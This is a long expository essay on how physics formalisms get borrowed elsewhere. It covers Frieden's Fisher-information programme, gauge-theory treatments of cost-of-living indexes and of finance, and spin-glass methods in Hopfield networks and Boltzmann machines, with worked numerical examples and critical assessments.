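In *Fisher Information*, the introduction to his online essay at the University of Arizona, Frieden admits that the first edition of his book contained errors, but calls them minor and says he corrected them in the 2004 second edition. He warns readers against book reviews on the internet and points out that journals such as *Physical Review* had reviewed nearly all the ideas. This does not answer the main criticism, because the problem with the derivation of Schrödinger's equation is an assumption, which correcting the algebra would not remove.

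In the University of Arizona's *Extreme Physical Information (EPI)* (2016), he gives a better reply to the suspicion that he has only renamed the action. He argues that an ordinary Lagrangian needs energies, and that nobody has found a suitable energy in some subjects, such as population dynamics, whereas his own Lagrangian needs only information. He also denies that J is arbitrary, because in physics it follows from an invariance principle, such as the conservation of flow.

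Particle physicists rely heavily on invariance to narrow the choice of Lagrangian, but it rarely leaves only one candidate. If a theory has a single field φ with one value at each point, the symmetry of special relativity permits any function of φ as the potential. Physicists still have to choose the function and test that choice by experiment.

Frieden's account of where the constraints come from has also changed. In *A Critical Comparison of Three Information-Based Approaches to Physics* (2000), Frieden and Soffer compared his principle with E. T. Jaynes's method of maximum entropy and with a simpler method of minimising Fisher information. They argued that both methods need subjective inputs, whereas the constraints in extreme physical information follow from the principle itself. The online essay, by contrast, lists three ways to proceed, the last of which is to set J to zero and use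 constraints taken from data. Frieden acknowledges there that this brings in the observer's biases.

### The derivation from Hardy's axioms

For years Frieden had assumed that his principle holds. In 2001 the physicist Lucien Hardy showed that quantum theory follows from five axioms. Frieden and the cancer researcher Robert Gatenby tried to derive Frieden's principle from those axioms in *Principle of Maximum Fisher Information from Hardy's Axioms Applied to Statistical Systems* (2013).

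In one dimension, the argument goes as follows. A particle lies somewhere on a line of length L, and e is the typical error in measuring its position. The number of positions that an observer can tell apart is about N = L/e. By the Cramér-Rao bound, e is at least 1/√I, so

N ≤ L√I.

Frieden and Gatenby take Hardy's axiom that N is a maximum and assume that it also applies to noisy observations. They conclude that I must be a maximum too.

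The last step does not follow. If N is fixed, the inequality requires I to be at least N²/L², but I could be larger. Hardy's work is also a doubtful source for the premise. Hardy defines N as the largest number of states that a single measurement can reliably distinguish. This gives each system its own N but does not imply that nature maximizes N or anything else.

Even if the derivation were sound, it would not determine J. Frieden and Gatenby explain that maximising I without a constraint would make it infinite, so they introduce J and set it equal to the maximum possible value of I. Their follow-up, *Derivation of Principle of Extreme Physical Information* (2014), defines J as the integral of "some continuous function" of q and of a known source, such as mass, electric current or biological fitness. It also states that determining J requires some prior physical knowledge in every problem.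 For electromagnetism, they start with a continuity condition on the potentials and a J that contains the charges and currents, and arrive at a wave equation with them as its source.

The new argument is therefore about why I − J should be stationary, whereas the critics mainly complained that a free choice of J can make almost any law satisfy that requirement.

### Predictions, tumours and markets

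Successful predictions would be a stronger reply than any derivation, and Frieden lists two dozen in the University of Arizona's *A "Cooperative" Universe* (2016). One was that the Higgs particle would have a mass of no more than 207 GeV. This held, since the particle physicists found in 2012 has a mass of about 125 GeV. But the next prediction on the list was that the Higgs particle is equally likely to be anywhere in space and time, and so might never be detected.

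Outside physics, the results depend heavily on what is chosen to stand in for J. In Frieden and Gatenby's examples, J increases with reproductive fitness when cells grow, and with the expected value of the production function when investors accumulate capital. These choices may be sensible, but each is a hypothesis about biology or economics and needs evidence from that field.

When Frieden's equations leave some constants undetermined, he fixes them by imagining a game against nature, which he describes in the University of Arizona's *The Knowledge Acquisition Game*. A "demon" that wants to give away as little information as possible makes the last move and picks the constants that minimise the Fisher information. In the work on cancer, this implies that the mass of a tumour that has not spread grows in proportion to t^1.618, where t is its age and the exponent is the golden ratio. Frieden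 also concludes that a doctor's estimate of when such a tumour began will be wrong by about 30 per cent on average.

This is a proper prediction because the rule fixes the exponent in advance. Testing it would take good data. Doubling a tumour's age should multiply its mass by 3.07, compared with 2.83 for an exponent of 1.5, and doctors seldom leave a tumour untreated for long enough to measure the difference. Even a close match would support the growth law more than the information-based explanation for it, since other models of growth can also produce power laws.

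For financial markets, Frieden and the economist Raymond Hawkins set J to zero and use known facts about prices as constraints. This replaces the free choice of J with a free choice of constraints. Frieden reports that the results agree with the lognormal prices of the Black-Scholes model, but this is weak support because real returns have fatter tails than lognormal prices imply.

The application to human societies, which Frieden developed with Maurice Yolles, is looser still. J represents a group's ideals and I its practice, so the requirement that I − J be a minimum becomes the claim that groups tend to live by their ideals, though imperfectly. One finding is that if the parts of a society grow at constant, unregulated rates, one part will eventually dominate. This follows from compound growth, without any information theory. If one group grows by 3 per cent a year and another by 2 per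 cent, the first will eventually make up nearly the whole population.

### Work the idea has stimulated

Lavis and Streater called the book "fundamentally flawed" but thought it might stimulate new and interesting work. They said at the outset that they would not have reviewed it if the method were clearly hopeless. Streater seems to have been less hopeful later, since he included physics from Fisher information in *Lost Causes in and beyond Physics* (2007), his book on research topics that had reached a dead end or remained highly controversial.

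Some later researchers have kept the mathematics and changed the justification. Srivastava (2018), in *The Relativity of Theory*, recovers the basic structure without bound information or a game against nature. Instead, an observer minimises Fisher information, subject to what they believe they know about the average of some quantity A(x). This makes the source of the physics clearer, but A now appears in the equation where a potential would, and somebody has to choose it. *Information Topography* (2025), a talk about a simplified model of information flow, contains a conjecture based on Frieden's principle, with particular entropies in place of I and J. Specifying these entropies in advance at least allows the conjecture to be wrong.

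The clearest success is in optics, Frieden's own field. More than 35 years ago he suggested that diffraction, the spreading of light as it travels, spreads out the probable positions of photons as much as possible. *Free-space Optical Diffraction and the Fisher Information* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a model of how light beams propagate, showing that diffraction in free space always minimises the Fisher information associated with the beam's intensity. The paper derives this statement about information from the physics of light, which is the reverse of what Frieden's programme required.

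## Gauge theory and the cost of living

Users of Frieden's equations had to supply a term themselves, and economists who borrow gauge theory make a similar choice that decides their result. In 1996 Pia Malaney wrote a doctoral thesis at Harvard that applied the geometry behind electromagnetism to the measurement of inflation. She wrote one chapter with the mathematician Eric Weinstein, and in November 2021 the two presented a more ambitious version at the University of Chicago. Governments use price indexes to adjust pensions and tax brackets, so a mistake in the theory could affect a great deal of money.

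### The index number problem

A price index compares the cost of living at two dates, but people buy different things at each. Let p₀ and q₀ be the prices and quantities at the earlier date, and p₁ and q₁ those at the later one. The Laspeyres index prices the old basket at both dates, and the Paasche index prices the new one:

P_L = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ and P_P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁,

where the sums run over all goods.

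In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists advising the US Senate, illustrated the problem with beef and chicken. At first each costs $1 a pound, and the consumer buys a pound of each. Later beef costs $1.60 and chicken $0.80, and the consumer buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken. The price of the old basket has risen from $2.00 to $2.40, or 20 per cent. The new basket costs $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the original prices, a rise of 2.9 per cent. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, consider the two formulas equally plausible and favour their geometric mean, the Fisher index, which gives 11.1 per cent here.

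The economist Alexander Konüs proposed a more ambitious index in 1924. It compares the lowest cost of reaching the same level of satisfaction at the two dates, which makes sense as long as tastes stay the same. A consumer with Cobb-Douglas utility spends a fixed share of the budget on each good unless tastes change. If this consumer has Cobb-Douglas utility, the fall in beef's share from 50 to 44 per cent means that tastes have changed, and it is no longer clear what "the same level of satisfaction" means. Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell were working on this problem in 1972.

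François Divisia's index, from the 1920s, follows prices continuously. If w_i is the share of spending that goes on good i, the index P changes according to

d ln P = Σ w_i d ln p_i.

The Divisia index weights each percentage price change by the item's share of the budget, so a 1 per cent rise in the price of something that takes up 40 per cent of the budget adds 0.4 per cent to the index. Over a very short interval, the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes both reduce to this formula. Both therefore converge to the Divisia index if statisticians link them over shorter and shorter intervals and prices and quantities change smoothly.

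### Connections and curvature

Currency exchange is the simplest example of the geometry. Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 0.85 pounds and a pound buys 1.32 dollars. Someone who changes a dollar into euros, then pounds, then back into dollars ends up with 0.90 × 0.85 × 1.32 ≈ 1.01 dollars. If Europe replaces every 100 euros with one new euro, a dollar buys 0.009 new euros and a new euro buys 85 pounds, but the round trip still yields 1.01 dollars.

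The freedom to redefine each currency separately is a gauge symmetry. The exchange rates are a connection, a rule for comparing amounts at points that each have their own units. Converting money along a route is parallel transport, and the 1 per cent left over at the end of the loop measures the curvature. If country i multiplies all its money amounts by λ_i, the rate U_ij from i to j becomes λ_j U_ij/λ_i. Every λ cancels when the rates are multiplied together round a loop.

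When the points form a continuous space with coordinates x and y, the connection has components A_x and A_y. Parallel transport changes an amount c by d ln c = A_x dx + A_y dy, and the curvature is

F = ∂A_y/∂x − ∂A_x/∂y.

If F is zero throughout a region without holes, the result depends only on where the path starts and ends. Physicists use the same cross-derivative condition to check whether a force has a potential. In electromagnetism, the connection consists of the electric and magnetic potentials, and the curvature consists of the fields.

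A connection also changes what it means for something to stay constant. In posts collected in The Portal Wiki's *Gauge Theory*, Weinstein describes gauge theory as a kind of differential calculus. An ordinary derivative is rise over run, and a gauge theory also has to work out the reference level for measuring the rise. A salary of $8,000 a month has an ordinary derivative of zero if the employer never changes it. But if the cost of living rises by 3 per cent a year, the salary falls by about 3 per cent a year relative to that reference level. Economists have long made this correction by calculating real wages. It is harder to decide what the reference level should be when tastes change.

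### A loop in prices and tastes

Suppose someone spends 80 per cent of their budget on good 1 and the rest on good 2, whose price never changes. The price of good 1 doubles. The person's tastes then shift so that they spend only 20 per cent on good 1, and then its price falls to its original level. Finally, their old tastes return.

| Step | Share spent on good 1 | Price of good 1 | Divisia index |
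|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Price doubles | 0.8 | 2 | 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 |
| Tastes shift | 0.2 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Price halves | 0.2 | 1 | 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 |
| Tastes return | 0.8 | 1 | 1.52 |

Prices and tastes are back where they began, but the index is 52 per cent higher because the rise in price had a weight of 0.8 and the equal fall had a weight of only 0.2.

In the geometric view, the index does not return to 1 because the connection has curvature. If x is the logarithm of the price of good 1 and w is the share spent on it, the connection is d ln P = w dx. Its curvature has size 1 everywhere, so the change in ln P is the area that the loop encloses. Here the area is 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. Going round the loop the other way would lower the index to 0.66, and five laps in the original direction would multiply it by 8. If w never changed, the loop would enclose no area and the index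 would return to 1.

### What Malaney and Weinstein proposed

The Portal Wiki's *The Index Number Problem* describes the thesis as replacing the ordinary derivative with an "economic derivative", which leads to an index equivalent to Divisia's. This derivative splits a new basket into a multiple of the old one and a part obtainable by barter. In the Boskin example, the new basket would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, the same as 1.4 pounds of each meat. The rest is a swap of 0.6 pounds of beef for 0.6 pounds of chicken, which were worth the same at those prices. The economic derivative counts the growth from 1 to 1.4 pounds of each meat as a real change and ignores the swap.

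The 2021 paper extends this to changing tastes. Poincaré told Walras that economists may relabel utility with any increasing function. The paper's gauge group consists of the smooth, increasing relabellings of the positive numbers, written Diff⁺(R⁺). Each point of the underlying space is a possible set of tastes, and all the utility functions that express those tastes lie above it.

A connection on this space would match levels of satisfaction before and after a change of tastes. According to Weinstein's posts in The Portal Wiki's *Ordinal Utility*, tastes alone do not single out one connection, but prices do, because they mark the cheapest basket on each indifference curve. The resulting rule can be stated without this machinery. If a person needs c dollars now, then after a small change they need

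dc = Σ q_i dp_i

more, where q_i is the amount of good i that they currently choose. A change of tastes at constant prices requires no adjustment. Dividing by c gives the Divisia formula.

Weinstein claims this solves a problem that Fisher and Shell thought insoluble. He also recalls an objection from Kenneth Arrow, who had proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Arrow thought that one person with changing tastes was like a crowd of people with different tastes, so the same theorem would apply. Weinstein answered that a person changes gradually into their later self, whereas one member of a crowd never turns into another, and that people in a market have prices to guide the comparison. This is a good answer to Arrow, because the theorem doesn't cover rules that use prices and a continuous path. The answer doesn't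 settle whether this particular rule measures welfare.

### Nguyen's restatement

Weinstein has said that economists cannot calculate inflation because they do not know gauge theory. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does know it, tried to explain the 2021 paper to readers who know only calculus. *A Response to Economics as Gauge Theory* (Nguyen, 2021) uses an example with two goods and a utility of q₁q₂. The baskets (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) lie on the indifference curve labeled 4. If both goods cost $1, the cheapest of these baskets is (2, 2). Doubling every utility changes the label to 8, but the curve and its cheapest basket stay the same.

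Now let the utility be q₁^t q₂, with t rising from 1 to 2 while prices stay the same. Someone with $12 buys six units of each good at the start, and eight of good 1 and four of good 2 at the end. Constructing a price index requires deciding how much money, f(c), would make this person as well off at the end as c dollars did at the start. The index is then f(c)/c.

The paper's Corollary 1 expresses the cost-of-living index in this form, with the Malaney-Weinstein connection supplying f. Nguyen points out that the formula holds for every connection. In plain English, he writes, the most general index is "the ratio of an arbitrarily chosen adjusted price to a base price", which is a tautology.

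Conjecture 2, one of two in the paper, describes all the consistent ways of matching old indifference curves to new ones and relates them to the mathematical objects that define connections. Nguyen shows that this is true for standard reasons. A rule for carrying something along any path determines what happens over a tiny step, and a rule for tiny steps can be added up along any path. But the conjecture covers every possible index, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

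Under Conjecture 1, only one way of matching the curves meets three conditions: no adjustment is needed when no time passes, going backwards undoes an adjustment, and adjustments over successive periods combine. Nguyen finds that this appears to be false as worded, because the rule f(c) = c, under which equal spending always means equal welfare, also meets all three. He suspects Malaney and Weinstein meant that their connection is the natural one, just as a curved surface has one natural rule for carrying arrows along it, but he doesn't see in what sense it is natural.

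Nguyen warns readers that he has no training in economics, and his counterexample reflects this slightly. No economist would use the rule f(c) = c, because it would put inflation at zero even if every price doubled. His example also keeps prices constant, and the Malaney-Weinstein rule requires no adjustment in that case either, so the example cannot show how the two rules differ. One online commenter found the reply rather basic and hardly the final word. It is basic, but Nguyen's point is largely that the results themselves become simple once he has translated them.

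Nguyen's method is to restate each result without the borrowed mathematics and see whether anything remains that people in the receiving field would want to know. It is a useful test for any borrowed formalism. A result can pass even if it is easy to state in other words. Slutsky symmetry, for example, is easy to state without mentioning potentials, and it is still a claim about consumers that data could refute. Corollary 1 fails because its restatement contains no claim about prices or people.

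The claim that different indexes converge does better, because it translates into a theorem. But economists had known that theorem since about 1980, as the economist Robert Murphy acknowledges in a podcast that defends Weinstein.

### The case for the connection

Murphy interviewed Weinstein and discussed his ideas in the Mises Institute's *Eric Weinstein’s Challenge to Mainstream Mathematical Economics*, a December 2025 episode. In the transcript, which Buyside Digest reposted, Murphy argues that economists have dismissed Weinstein too easily. He says Weinstein is "not bluffing", although the approach may turn out to be a dead end. Murphy belongs to the Austrian school, which distrusts mathematical models of the economy, so he does not want economists to adopt the theory wholesale. He points out that Harvard accepted Malaney's thesis and that her adviser, the later Nobel laureate Eric Maskin,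 liked it. Their approval is a reason to read the work carefully, but it does not answer Nguyen, who was writing about the later paper.

Murphy's best argument is a story that gives the connection an economic meaning. A single man of 20 in Phoenix receives $100 and buys the basket of goods he likes best. Every ten minutes he may swap his basket for another with the same market value. Twenty years later he is married with two children in Miami, and has kept trading as his tastes and the available goods changed. The market value of his basket is now what the original $100 has become. This requires no comparison between the young man's utility and the older man's, because he only chooses between baskets at a single moment.

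The story also answers Nguyen's complaint that nothing singles out this connection, because two conditions determine it. If tastes stay the same, the index should agree with Konüs's. This fixes the response to prices at dc = Σ q_i dp_i, since that is what it costs to remain on the same indifference curve. If only tastes change, the person should need no adjustment. Any small change combines a change in prices with a change in tastes, so the two conditions cover every case.

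The first condition is hard to dispute, but the second is an economic and ethical judgement. Suppose someone develops an illness and starts to want an expensive diet. Prices and their income haven't changed, so the rule counts them as well off as before.

Economists could instead assume that equal values of the utility function q₁^w q₂^(1−w) mean equal welfare, even after w has changed. This rule also agrees with Konüs while tastes are constant. In the loop above, when the person loses interest in good 1 at its high price, the rule multiplies the index by 2^(−0.6), and the index ends at exactly 1. The rule's weakness is that this adjustment depends on units. Measuring good 1 in half-pounds instead of pounds would change it, as changing from litres to bottles changed the direction of Irving Fisher's arrow.

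The loop also exposes a weakness in the Malaney-Weinstein rule. Someone who starts with $100 and follows Murphy's procedure finishes with $152. Their tastes and the prices are the same as at the start, so they can buy 52 per cent more of both goods. Yet the rule treats $152 now as equivalent to $100 then. Anyone with those tastes would prefer the larger sum, so it is hard to accept the rule as a measure of the cost of living. The barter story seems to measure something closer to the return on an investment. This person did well because most of their wealth was in good 1 while its price rose, and little of it was when the price fell.

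Weinstein replies that path dependence is a feature, and he likens economists who want to remove it to flat-earthers, calling them a "flat market society". But the term "curvature" only describes the discrepancy. A surveyor can check the earth's curvature against independent measurements, whereas the curvature here comes from the weights in the chosen index, and a different rule gives zero curvature for the same prices and tastes.

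Economists can also deal with changing tastes by choosing the tastes of one date and comparing both sets of prices by those tastes, which gives 1 for the loop. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* measures welfare with unstable preferences without using gauge theory. These approaches also require a choice, since the tastes of 1990 and those of 2020 can give different answers, but the choice is explicit.

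Collecting the data would be another difficulty. In a comment on Murphy (2025), *Ep. 471 Reaction to Eric Weinstein on Gauge Theory in Economics*, a listener who works in industrial mathematics asked how anyone would estimate changing preferences for hundreds of thousands of people and millions of products. Weinstein has said that he has no inflation figures of his own and that he and Malaney corrected the theory. He does offer the Boskin example as one that the commission could not compute. If its prices and spending shares move in straight lines between the two dates, the Divisia formula gives inflation of 11.07 per cent, while the ordinary Fisher index, which uses only the two end points, gives 11.10 per cent.

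### Chain drift

Statisticians who compile official indexes call what happens in the loop "chain drift" and treat it as an error. Diewert and Shimizu cite Correa Walsh's 1901 test, under which the linked index should return to 1 if prices and quantities return to their original values.

In their example, a shop normally sells 10 units of a product at $1. It halves the price for one period, and shoppers buy 5,000 units. In the next period the price returns to $1, but people have stocked up and buy only one unit. Sales then recover to 10. Another product sells 100 units at $1 throughout. By the end, every price and quantity is back to normal, but the linked Laspeyres index is 1.87 and the linked Paasche index is 0.51, instead of 1. The Fisher index is much closer at 0.98, though repeated sales would add to its error.

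Nobody's tastes changed in this example. People stockpiled the product when it was cheap and used it later, so a statistician who interpreted the drift as meaningful curvature would be mistaking stockpiling for a change in tastes. More frequent data would not necessarily help, because convergence to a single index requires prices and quantities to change smoothly, and in weekly supermarket data they change abruptly.

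Diewert and Shimizu recommend multilateral indexes, which compare many periods at once. One common method calculates the Fisher index between two dates through each period in the data, then takes the geometric mean of the results. The comparison between any two dates is then the same whether it is calculated directly or through other dates. In gauge theory terms, the method replaces a curved connection with a flat one. However, adding a new month of data can change the comparisons between earlier months, so statisticians must decide how to link the new results to figures they have already published.

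Weinstein has a stronger case when he objects that the theory behind official indexes relies on homothetic preferences, under which people with the same tastes divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Diewert and Shimizu's proof that the Fisher index can equal the Konüs index assumes such preferences, and they concede that many price statisticians find the assumptions unrealistic. But they also give a proof for the closely related Törnqvist index that does not need homothetic preferences. Both proofs assume that tastes stay the same, so Malaney and Weinstein were right that the theory has a gap when tastes change.

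### Arbitrage as curvature

Malaney and Weinstein borrowed only the geometry of gauge theory. In physics the connection also has equations of motion, such as Maxwell's equations for the electromagnetic field, and these produce most of the predictions. In 1997 Kirill Ilinski tried to supply a counterpart to these equations for financial markets.

Ilinski, in *Physics of Finance*, extends the currency picture to time. Exchange rates carry money between assets, and interest carries it from one date to the next. The gauge symmetry is the freedom to redefine units, as when a company splits each of its shares in two. To find the curvature, compare buying a share at S₁ and selling it at S₂ with leaving the money in the bank at an interest rate r for the same time Δ:

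F = S₂ / (S₁ e^(rΔ)) − 1.

If the share price rises from 100 to 103 while interest adds 1 per cent, F is about 2 per cent. Ilinski calls such an excess return arbitrage. He then assumes that the probability of a price history falls exponentially with the amount of arbitrage in it, as in a Boltzmann distribution. Investors' money corresponds to electric charge, and it flows towards profitable opportunities, which removes them.

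From these assumptions Ilinski derived lognormal prices and, with a colleague, the Black-Scholes equation. Sornette, in *Gauge theory of Finance?*, replied that neither result tests the theory. This is the same Didier Sornette whose model of crashes Ilinski criticised. Sornette showed that the derivation of lognormal prices is a longer version of the familiar one. Ilinski considers a trader who buys and sells the same share simultaneously because the direction of the price is unknown. With x = ln(S₂/S₁), the combined return is

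S₂/S₁ + S₁/S₂ − 2 ≈ x².

An exponential probability then gives exp(−kx²), a bell curve for x, where k is a constant. This is the random walk that Osborne and Samuelson had already used, and it depends on the exponential rule and on the particular trade Ilinski chose. The Black-Scholes derivation likewise reduces to the usual hedging argument when the uncertainty goes to zero. Sornette compares this with general relativity, which must agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, although that agreement doesn't count in its favor.

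Sornette also asks why the Boltzmann rule should apply to a market. Physicists can justify it from the properties of physical systems, but Ilinski postulates it. Later work such as *A path integral based model for stocks and order dynamics* (2018) still builds on Ilinski's model, in which price histories become less probable the further they are from zero arbitrage.

The most damaging objection is that nonzero curvature need not mean a riskless profit. If a share price follows a pure random walk, nobody can make a riskless profit from it, yet Ilinski's F is nonzero at almost every step. In the currency loop, the trader can see all three rates before starting, so the extra cent is a certain profit. But nobody knows the share's later price, S₂, until it is too late to buy at S₁, so the gain or loss that the same formula measures is a matter of luck.

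## Energy functions and spin-glass methods in neural networks

Ilinski had to assume that markets follow a Boltzmann rule. The physicist John Hopfield, who borrowed the energy function of a magnet in 1982, did not need such an assumption, because he was designing an artificial network and could choose rules to which the function applied. An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Physicists applied their existing methods for disordered magnets to these networks and got results that engineers could use and mathematicians could later prove.

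### Spin glasses

An ordinary magnet has two states of lowest energy, one with all its spins up and one with all of them down. A spin glass is a magnetic material, such as copper containing a little manganese, in which some couplings are positive and others negative, so some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. Suppose spins A, B and C all have negative couplings with one another. If A points up and B points down, C must point the same way as one of them, so at least one coupling is always unsatisfied. Physicists call this frustration.

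In the 1970s, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model of spin glasses in which every spin interacts with every other. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, trace it to the Ising model. Its energy has the same form as the Ising model's, −Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, but the couplings Jᵢⱼ are random. Frustration gives this energy many valleys, which are states where flipping any single spin would raise the energy. According to the physicist Marc Mézard in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), this interested people who study memory because a spin glass has many states, while an ordinary magnet has two and can store one bit. Using a spin glass's states to store information requires a way to choose where the valleys are.

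### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used such valleys to build an associative memory, which retrieves a whole item from a part of it. Hopfield's neurons have the values 1 and 0, but the mathematics is simpler if each neuron Sᵢ is +1 or −1. The energy is then

E = −Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs. To store a set of patterns, the designer sets Jᵢⱼ to the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over the patterns, where ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern. Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the coupling between neurons that agree in it and subtracts 1 from the others. The rule resembles a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb, that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when they are active together.

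To recall a pattern, the network updates one neuron at a time. Neuron i adds up its input, hᵢ = Σ JᵢⱼSⱼ, and takes the sign of the result, or stays as it is if the input is zero. Only the terms that contain Sᵢ can change, so if the neuron flips from Sᵢ to Sᵢ′, the energy changes by

ΔE = −(Sᵢ′ − Sᵢ)hᵢ = −2|hᵢ|.

The energy can never rise, and because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually come to rest in a valley.

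Suppose a network of four neurons stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). Then J₁₂ and J₃₄ are 1, and the other four couplings are −1. The pattern satisfies all six couplings, so its energy is −6. If the network starts from (−1, +1, −1, −1), where the first neuron is wrong, three couplings are satisfied and three are not, so the energy is 0. The first neuron's input is (1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so it flips to +1 and the energy falls to −6. The inputs to the other neurons already have the right signs, so the network recovers the pattern in any update order. The reversed pattern, (−1, −1, +1, +1), also has an energy of −6, and the network would end there if it started with three neurons wrong.

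The proof requires symmetric couplings, Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. Economists test the same condition with the Slutsky matrix, since the inputs hᵢ can be the slopes of an energy only if their cross-derivatives match. Without symmetry, a network can cycle forever, as when neuron 1 copies neuron 2 while neuron 2 does the opposite of neuron 1. Connections between brain cells need not be symmetric. When Hopfield simulated 30 neurons with random asymmetric couplings, the network usually still settled, but it sometimes cycled or wandered chaotically within a small region.

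Humphreys requires that a template's construction assumptions be checked. In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers doubt that anyone can do this for the model, because temperature and phase transitions do not correspond to anything measurable in neural networks. This is a serious problem if the model is meant as a theory of the brain, but much less of one for an artificial memory, because its builder chooses the couplings and the update rule.

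### How many patterns fit

Each additional pattern adds noise to the neurons' inputs. For 10 random patterns in 100 neurons, Hopfield estimated that each neuron had a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong, so a stored pattern had about a 40 per cent chance of containing no errors. The figure in the simulation was 60 per cent. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up far from where they started. Hopfield concluded that a network of N neurons could store about 0.15N patterns.

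The noise estimate covers only the first round of updates. Each wrong neuron then disturbs the others, and calculating where this process ends requires a theory of the valleys themselves. Spin-glass theorists had one. They could calculate the average of log Z over the random couplings, which gives the free energy of a typical system. Averaging Z itself is easier but can mislead, because a few rare cases may dominate the average, as a few large fortunes do in Peters's coin game. The replica method gets round this with the identity

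log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings, and physicists can average it. They then let n shrink to zero in the resulting formula.

This was not a proof, because the values of a function at whole numbers do not determine its behaviour near zero. For example, sin(πn) is zero at every whole number, but its slope at n = 0 is π. Adding it to the formula would change the answer without changing any value the physicists had calculated. They also took the limits in the wrong order, letting the system grow infinitely large before letting n shrink. Finally, they had to guess how similar the replicas are. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair is equally similar. This guess gave Sherrington and Kirkpatrick a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for spins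 that can only point up or down. Giorgio Parisi found a better answer around 1980, and the mathematicians Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand proved it in the 2000s.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, applied the replica method to Hopfield's network and found a capacity of about 0.14 patterns per neuron (more precisely 0.138, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons). The stored patterns are the deepest minima of the energy function only below about 0.05 patterns per neuron. Between 0.05 and 0.138 the network can still recall them, although deeper minima exist, and above 0.138 recall collapses. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987), in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*, calculated that below the limit fewer than 1.5 per cent of the neurons are wrong when the network recalls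 a pattern.

Hopfield's figure of 0.15 is close to the predicted value but is only a rough test of it. His simulations used small networks, in which the collapse is gradual, and neurons with values 1 and 0, which by his own estimate store half as many patterns as ±1 neurons at the same accuracy. Simulations of larger networks with ±1 neurons are a better test and put the collapse at about 0.14. Amit and colleagues assumed replica symmetry but argued that the resulting error hardly affects recall, and simulations supported this.

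The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron comes from Hopfield's energy function and does not apply to all associative memories. Apart from a constant, this energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps between the network's state and each stored pattern. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the squares with higher powers, which made the number of patterns the network can store grow faster than the number of neurons.

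### Proofs for learning problems

Physicists also used the replica method to calculate how many examples a learner needs. In the standard problem, the "teacher" is a perceptron, a simple network that labels random inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. Its n weights are hidden, and each is +1 or −1. A "student" sees the labeled inputs and tries to predict the labels of new ones. The replica method predicted that even the best possible student makes mistakes until it has about 1.249n examples, when it suddenly begins to predict perfectly.

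*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) proves this prediction and similar ones for a large family of models. The method gradually transforms the hard problem into simple ones with known free energies and tracks the difference along the way. In *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019), Reeves and Pfister describe their own proof for a model with linear outputs.

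The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent random numbers and that the student is given everything about the teacher except the weights. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so we cannot use the theorem to calculate how many photographs a network needs. But its premises are explicit, and anyone can generate data that satisfy them.

The theory also shows how well a practical algorithm can do. Generalized approximate message passing, which is closely related to equations from spin-glass theory, learns the perceptron's rule perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples contain enough information to determine the rule, but the algorithm doesn't find it. Barbier and colleagues tend to think that no efficient algorithm can. In another problem, where the label depends only on whether the weighted sum is large, whatever its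 sign, one example per weight is enough in principle, but message passing needs about 1.566. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers between its input and output learned this rule only approximately, even with a considerably larger training set.

In 2025 physicists extended such calculations to two-layer networks with about as many training examples as weights. In several cases theorists had solved earlier, a large network was equivalent to a simpler method that cannot learn new features from the data, so the newer calculations are closer to how networks behave in practice.

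### Boltzmann machines and the Nobel Prize

Hopfield's network retrieves stored patterns. Between 1983 and 1985, Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others developed the Boltzmann machine, which can generate new patterns similar to its training data. It visits states according to the Boltzmann distribution, so it sometimes moves to a state of higher energy. Its visible neurons represent the data, and its hidden neurons let it capture more complicated regularities.

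Training adjusts the couplings to make the data more probable. Differentiating the logarithm of exp(−E/T)/Z gives the rule

change in Jᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨SᵢSⱼ⟩ in the data − ⟨SᵢSⱼ⟩ in the machine,

where the brackets stand for averages. The machine's average comes from the derivative of log Z, so the partition function contributes directly to the learning rule. If the machine has only two neurons, both visible, and T is 1, its average is tanh J. If the two neurons agree in 90 per cent of the data, the data average is 0.8, and learning stops at J = ln 3, or about 1.10.

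In a Boltzmann machine, the computer draws random numbers in a way that produces the Boltzmann distribution, so no heat bath is needed to justify it. The form of the energy function is also fixed in advance. It has terms only for single neurons and pairs of neurons, which limits what a machine with a given number of hidden neurons can represent. A statistician could derive the same learning rule from maximum likelihood without mentioning physics.

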